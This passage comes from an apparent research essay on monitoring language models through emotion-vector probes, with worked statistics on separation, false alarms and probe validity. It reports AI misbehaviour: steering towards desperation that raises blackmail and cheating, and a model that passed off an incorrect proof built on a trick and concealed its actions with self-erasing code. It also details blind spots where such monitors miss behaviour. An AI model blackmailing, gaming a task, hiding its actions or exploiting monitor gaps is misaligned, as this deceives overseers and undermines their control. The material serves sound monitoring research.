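It would be even more informative to swap the parts. The researcher could combine the plane part of "desperate" with the remainder of "nervous", and the plane part of "nervous" with the remainder of "desperate", then run the blackmail test with both hybrids. If the plane controls blackmail, the first hybrid should raise the rate, and if the remainder does, the second should.

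The test should cover several behaviours, including tone, refusal and cheating, because results may differ between them. It should steer at small strengths in both directions and count garbled replies separately. It should also repeat the split with three, ten and forty components. Arousal is partly on PC3, so if two axes fail, adding a third might be enough.

No one appears to have published this comparison. Only Anthropic could run it on Claude, but other researchers could run it on the Gemma 2 models, which Google has released. Hollowell has already computed emotion vectors for the versions trained as assistants.

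## What low explained variance means for monitoring

Unlike steering, monitoring reads a model's activations without changing them. As the model runs, a program projects them onto an emotion vector and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring for strong desperation or anger, which could trigger closer checks of the output, human review, or steering to calm the model. Desperation is an obvious candidate because adding the "desperate" vector makes Claude blackmail and cheat more often.

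In Gemma 2 27B, projecting onto all 171 emotion vectors takes about 790,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 27 billion to run the model. Showing only valence and arousal gives the operator less to watch but saves almost no computation.

### What a two-axis display leaves out

If two emotions have the same valence and arousal, the difference between their vectors is perpendicular to both axes. The activations can then move from one emotion to the other without changing the valence or arousal reading. People rate anger and fear as nearly the same on both.

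Two of the transcripts that Sofroniew and colleagues examined show why a two-axis display may not be enough for monitoring. In one, a user asked how to keep young, lower-income players spending money in a mobile game. The "angry" reading rose as Claude considered the harm, and Claude refused. In the other, the "desperate" reading rose during a programming session when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. A two-axis display would probably show both as unpleasant and activated, but an operator would want to investigate only the second.

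A display of valence and arousal can also mislead when emotions are mixed. If the vectors for joy and fear are equally active, their valence readings roughly cancel, and the display shows high arousal and neutral valence, much as it might for surprise.

None of this depends on the 41 percent figure. Two axes could explain 95 percent of the variance among emotion vectors and still miss the one difference an operator needs to detect.

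### Separation and spread

A large share of variance doesn't make an axis good for detection either. PC1's 27 percent in Claude describes how far apart the averages for 171 emotions lie. A monitor has to tell particular states apart in single passages, and passages about the same emotion differ a lot. What counts is the gap between the averages of the two states, divided by the spread within each. For a direction $w$, this separation is

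$$d(w)=\frac{|w\cdot(m_1-m_2)|}{\sqrt{w^{\top}Sw}}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average activations in the two states, and $S$ is the covariance of passages within a state, which we take to be the same for both.

Suppose a monitor has to tell desperate passages from nervous ones, and one axis has 27 times as much variance among the emotion averages as another:

| | Broad axis | Narrow axis |
|---|---|---|
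| Variance among emotion averages | 27 | 1 |
| Gap between desperate and nervous | 5 | 2 |
| Standard deviation within each state | 5 | 0.5 |
| Separation | 1 | 4 |
| Correct with a threshold halfway between | 69% | 98% |

The gap is larger on the broad axis, but single passages vary ten times as much along it. (The percentages assume that readings follow a bell curve.)

The difference matters even more when the state is rare. If 1,000 of a million passages are desperate and the rest are nervous, a threshold three standard deviations above the average for nervous passages gives about 1,350 false alarms on either axis. The narrow axis catches 841 of the desperate passages, compared with 23 for the broad axis.

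Principal component analysis and detection look for different directions. PC1 is the direction of length one that maximises $w^{\top}Cw$, where $C$ is the covariance of all 171 emotion averages. That formula contains neither the two states of interest nor the spread within them. The direction that maximises the separation is Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936:

$$w\propto S^{-1}(m_1-m_2)$$

If the axes are uncorrelated, each axis's weight is its gap divided by its variance within a state. In the example, the weights are 5/25 = 0.2 for the broad axis and 2/0.25 = 8 for the narrow one. The resulting separation is 4.12, only slightly better than with the narrow axis alone.

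A probe made for one emotion can still fail if it ignores the spread along each axis. Using the plain difference between the nervous and desperate averages gives the axes weights of 5 and 2, and the separation drops to 1.16. Although this probe points exactly from nervous to desperate, the separation is low because nearly all the variation in its reading comes from the noisy axis.

With 4,608 coordinates, $S$ has more than ten million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a modest number of passages, so researchers use approximations. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance within the two states and ignores the correlations between coordinates. Sofroniew and colleagues avoid noisy directions more crudely, by removing the axes along which neutral text varies most.

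Removing the directions with the most variance in neutral text can make emotions much easier to detect. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed vectors for eight emotions from Reddit comments in two small Qwen2.5 models. At the layers they chose, a single component held more than 99 percent of the variance in neutral text. They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a comment with the emotion gets a higher reading than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Removing the neutral components raised AUROC, averaged over all layers, from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger, which suggests that those components mostly interfered with detection.

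For Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell measured how far each emotion vector's reading on stories about its emotion was above its average on ordinary text, in standard deviations of the ordinary-text readings. The median over the 171 vectors was 2.08. "Playful" was highest at 3.86, while "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt" were all below 1.2. If the stories had the same spread as ordinary text, a threshold three standard deviations above the ordinary-text average would catch about 80 percent of playful passages, 18 percent for the median emotion and under 4 percent for the four distress emotions. Hollowell suggests that distress is hard to separate because ordinary text contains so much of it. Telling one unpleasant emotion from another should be harder than telling emotional stories from ordinary text, which is what these figures measure.

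### Where the readings peak

Running all 171 probes picks up what a two-axis display misses, but the 171 readings aren't independent. Hollowell ran Gemma on 47,274 documents, about 25 million tokens of public text and chat logs, and found the passages where each vector's reading was highest. The top-20 lists for sixteen fear words had 320 entries in total but only 72 distinct peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages, as did "on edge" and "unnerved". In the joy family, eight of ten vectors peaked on the same token.

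This doesn't prove the vectors are interchangeable, because a terrifying passage should give high readings for both "frightened" and "scared", and the vectors may differ more on milder text. But alarms go off at extreme readings, where the fear vectors behaved, in Hollowell's words, as "a single racing-heart detector".

The token with the highest reading is often meaningless. For 52.6 percent of the vectors, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark or symbol, whitespace, or a function word such as "the". Numerals were the most common, because one collection of chats replaces people's names with labels like "NAME_1", and the reading often peaked on the digit. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 9 times out of 148.

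Random directions also often peak on such tokens. When Hollowell ran 200 of them through the same procedure, 66.0 percent of their peaks were on such tokens, compared with 51.5 percent for the emotion vectors. The emotion vectors therefore pick out words with content more often than random directions do, but not by a wide margin.

The passages around the peaks usually made more sense than the peaks themselves, with raised readings across whole emotional stretches. "Desperate" was an exception. Most of its top passages had no relevant emotion, and one came from a patent for a combustion engine. An alarm that responds to single tokens would flag irrelevant text like this for an operator to review. Averaging over a sentence or a paragraph should prevent some of these false alarms, though Hollowell didn't test this.

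### Passing and lasting emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text at hand and the next few words. They don't track a lasting state, like the sadness a person usually feels for a while after terrible news, even when reading something cheerful.

In one conversation, a user sent Claude a frantic message full of exclamation marks. The "calm" vector was almost inactive on the user's message and became active on Claude's measured reply. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector's activation jumped when the model read an email from the executive begging a colleague to keep his affair private. A monitor tracking that vector would have raised an alarm about the executive's desperation before the model had done anything.

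The position where a monitor takes its reading therefore matters. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings at the end of the user's message correlated at 0.59 with readings during Claude's reply, while readings at the last token before the reply correlated at 0.87. They also found separate vectors for the emotions of whoever is not speaking, nearly perpendicular to those for the current speaker. The current-speaker vectors are thus a poor way to track a user's distress during Claude's turn. Neither set is specific to Claude, since very similar vectors appear in dialogues between two people.

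A reading taken before the reply can help identify situations where blackmail is more likely, but not which replies will contain it. Across six versions of the blackmail test, with fifty replies to each, the "desperate" representation tended to be more active before the reply in versions that led to more blackmail. But all fifty replies to a version follow the same text, so they share the same reading.

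Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to build a probe for a lasting emotion. They had a model write dialogues in which a character felt one of 15 emotions and either showed it, hid it or talked about a neutral topic, and they trained a classifier to name the emotion from the activations. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier was right 71 percent of the time when the character showed the emotion, 76 percent when the character hid it and 39 percent when the topic was neutral. Random guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time.

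The probe failed on ordinary documents. The passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotion, and readings were very low overall. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Its high accuracy on new dialogues didn't reveal the problem, because they had the same quirks.

The failure doesn't rule out a lasting record of emotion, which could be nonlinear. The model could instead look up earlier text through attention whenever the emotion becomes relevant. In either case, a low "desperate" reading at one moment is weak evidence that desperation won't affect what comes next, so a monitor should keep a history of readings over the whole conversation.

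### Whether a probe measures the emotion it names

A probe named "fear" might respond to words that often go with fear. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares this to a screening test for depression that only detects patients who say "I am depressed". It argues for testing probes on texts that convey an emotion without emotion words. The stories used to derive the vectors for Claude and Gemma leave out the emotion's name and direct synonyms, but they still contain other words typical of it.

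*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compared a probe on a model's activations with a classifier that used only word frequencies. When choosing among ten emotions for new descriptions, the probe was right 63.6 percent of the time and the classifier 54.6 percent, so the activations added nine points. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right 10.6 percent of the time.

A monitor can also respond to scenes typical of an emotion rather than to the emotion itself. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports three features found by probing a Llama model's activations for boredom, excitement and confusion. The "boredom" feature made words like "wait" and "patience" more likely, the "excitement" feature "festival" and "camping", and the "confusion" feature "street" and "sidewalk". People do get bored while waiting, so a boredom monitor built on that feature would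 often be right, but might also respond to someone waiting happily for a friend.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, extends this worry to the emotion vectors in Claude. She suggests that the model may represent situations, such as having few options left or being under observation, and that emotion vectors pick up only the part of a situation that people describe in emotional language. The monitor would miss anything perpendicular to all 171 vectors.

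One of Peiris's examples comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" reading rose while the model made genuine attempts and fell once it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks a change of situation explains this better than an emotion does, but a person might also feel relieved at finding a shortcut. Under either explanation, the "desperate" reading was already falling when the model chose the trick, so an operator who looked only at the current level could miss the trick.

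In other episodes, the model hid what it had done, for example with code that erased itself. Anthropic found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active but reported no emotion readings, which Peiris proposes taking. If those readings showed no change, emotion monitoring would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

An emotion probe may also measure little more than whether a text is positive or negative. Khan and colleagues used readings from their eight emotion vectors to sort tweets into positive and negative. This was 89 and 91 percent accurate in the two models, close to the 92 and 93 percent they got from the full activations. Removing the emotion directions from the activations also made the models worse at judging tweets, by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random changes of the same size. On film reviews, the extra loss was too small to distinguish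 from chance. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism". The vectors are clearly useful for telling positive text from negative, but these tests can't show whether the fear vector detects fear.

Prompt wording is another possible source of error. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. It used 36 prompt versions, which combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, around identical tasks. Two probes had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they shared a wording but used different tasks, and 0.37 when their wordings differed. The paper estimated the reliability of comparisons between models at 0.018 on a scale up to 1. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

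This matters for Gemma's emotion vectors because all 205,200 stories came from one prompt. The close agreement between vectors from separate halves of the stories doesn't show that another prompt would give the same vectors. Emotion vectors are probably less sensitive to the prompt than Noël's probes, since anything the prompt adds equally to every emotion cancels when researchers subtract the grand mean. But Claude wrote the stories under an instruction to convey emotions through bodily sensations, which may be one reason the fear vectors respond so strongly to mentions of racing hearts.

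Asking the model how it feels isn't a good way to check a probe. Martorell and Bianchi had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were, from 0 to 9, at every turn of 100 conversations. Where ratings and probes agreed reliably, the probe reading before the question explained 2.0 percent of the variance in the ratings, and the reading at the start of the answer explained 13.6 percent. The question shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the previous reply.

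The ratings weren't specific either, since a rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 of 32 cases, and chance would give 8. Own probes did somewhat better than chance when Martorell and Bianchi took the strength of each link into account. The probes also passed two other tests. Steering along them changed the models' tone as expected, and telling the models to sound happy raised the happiness reading. The poor agreement is therefore more of a problem for the ratings than for the probes. For a monitor, the 3.1 is the troubling number, because an ordinary question could set off an alarm or hide one.

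### Choosing and checking a monitor

A valence reading is enough when the states differ mainly in valence and the operator can average over many passages. The average of 100 independent passages has a tenth of the spread of a single reading, so a separation of one standard deviation becomes ten. Sofroniew and colleagues found a change of this kind when they compared Claude before and after its training as an assistant. Readings for "gloomy" and "brooding" rose, and those for "playful" and "enthusiastic" fell. A two-axis display could show this shift towards lower valence and arousal.

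Operators need a probe for a specific emotion when they have to act on a single conversation, or when emotions with similar valence and arousal call for different responses. An alarm for unpleasant emotions in general would go off when Claude is angry about a harmful request, and it could miss the destructive actions that vectors for pleasant emotions made more likely.

To check a "desperate" probe, researchers should compare desperate passages with nervous, panicked and angry ones rather than with neutral text. Every premise should appear with every emotion, and the passages should come from several prompts and writers, with some of each held out for the final test. How well the probe separates desperation from the most similar emotion matters more than its average separation across emotions. If word counts or a valence-arousal reading do equally well on the same passages, the probe adds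 nothing to them.

Each probe also needs its own threshold, set using ordinary conversations. When Hollowell gave Gemma twelve short scenarios, each meant to evoke a particular emotion, the vector for that emotion never had the highest raw reading, because some vectors had high readings regardless of the scenario. After he subtracted each vector's average reading, the correct vector was among the top 15 of 171 every time. He made this correction after seeing the first result, so he considers the improvement only suggestive.

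Several alarms together can look like stronger evidence than they are. If two probes each gave a false alarm on 1 percent of passages and were independent, both would do so on one passage in 10,000. "Afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987. If their readings on ordinary text correlated that strongly, both would give a false alarm on about one passage in 120. More generally, $n$ readings with an average correlation of $r$ are worth about

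$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones, so sixteen fear probes with an average correlation of 0.9 would be worth 1.1. Operators can measure these correlations on ordinary text and treat probes that nearly always go off together as a single alarm.
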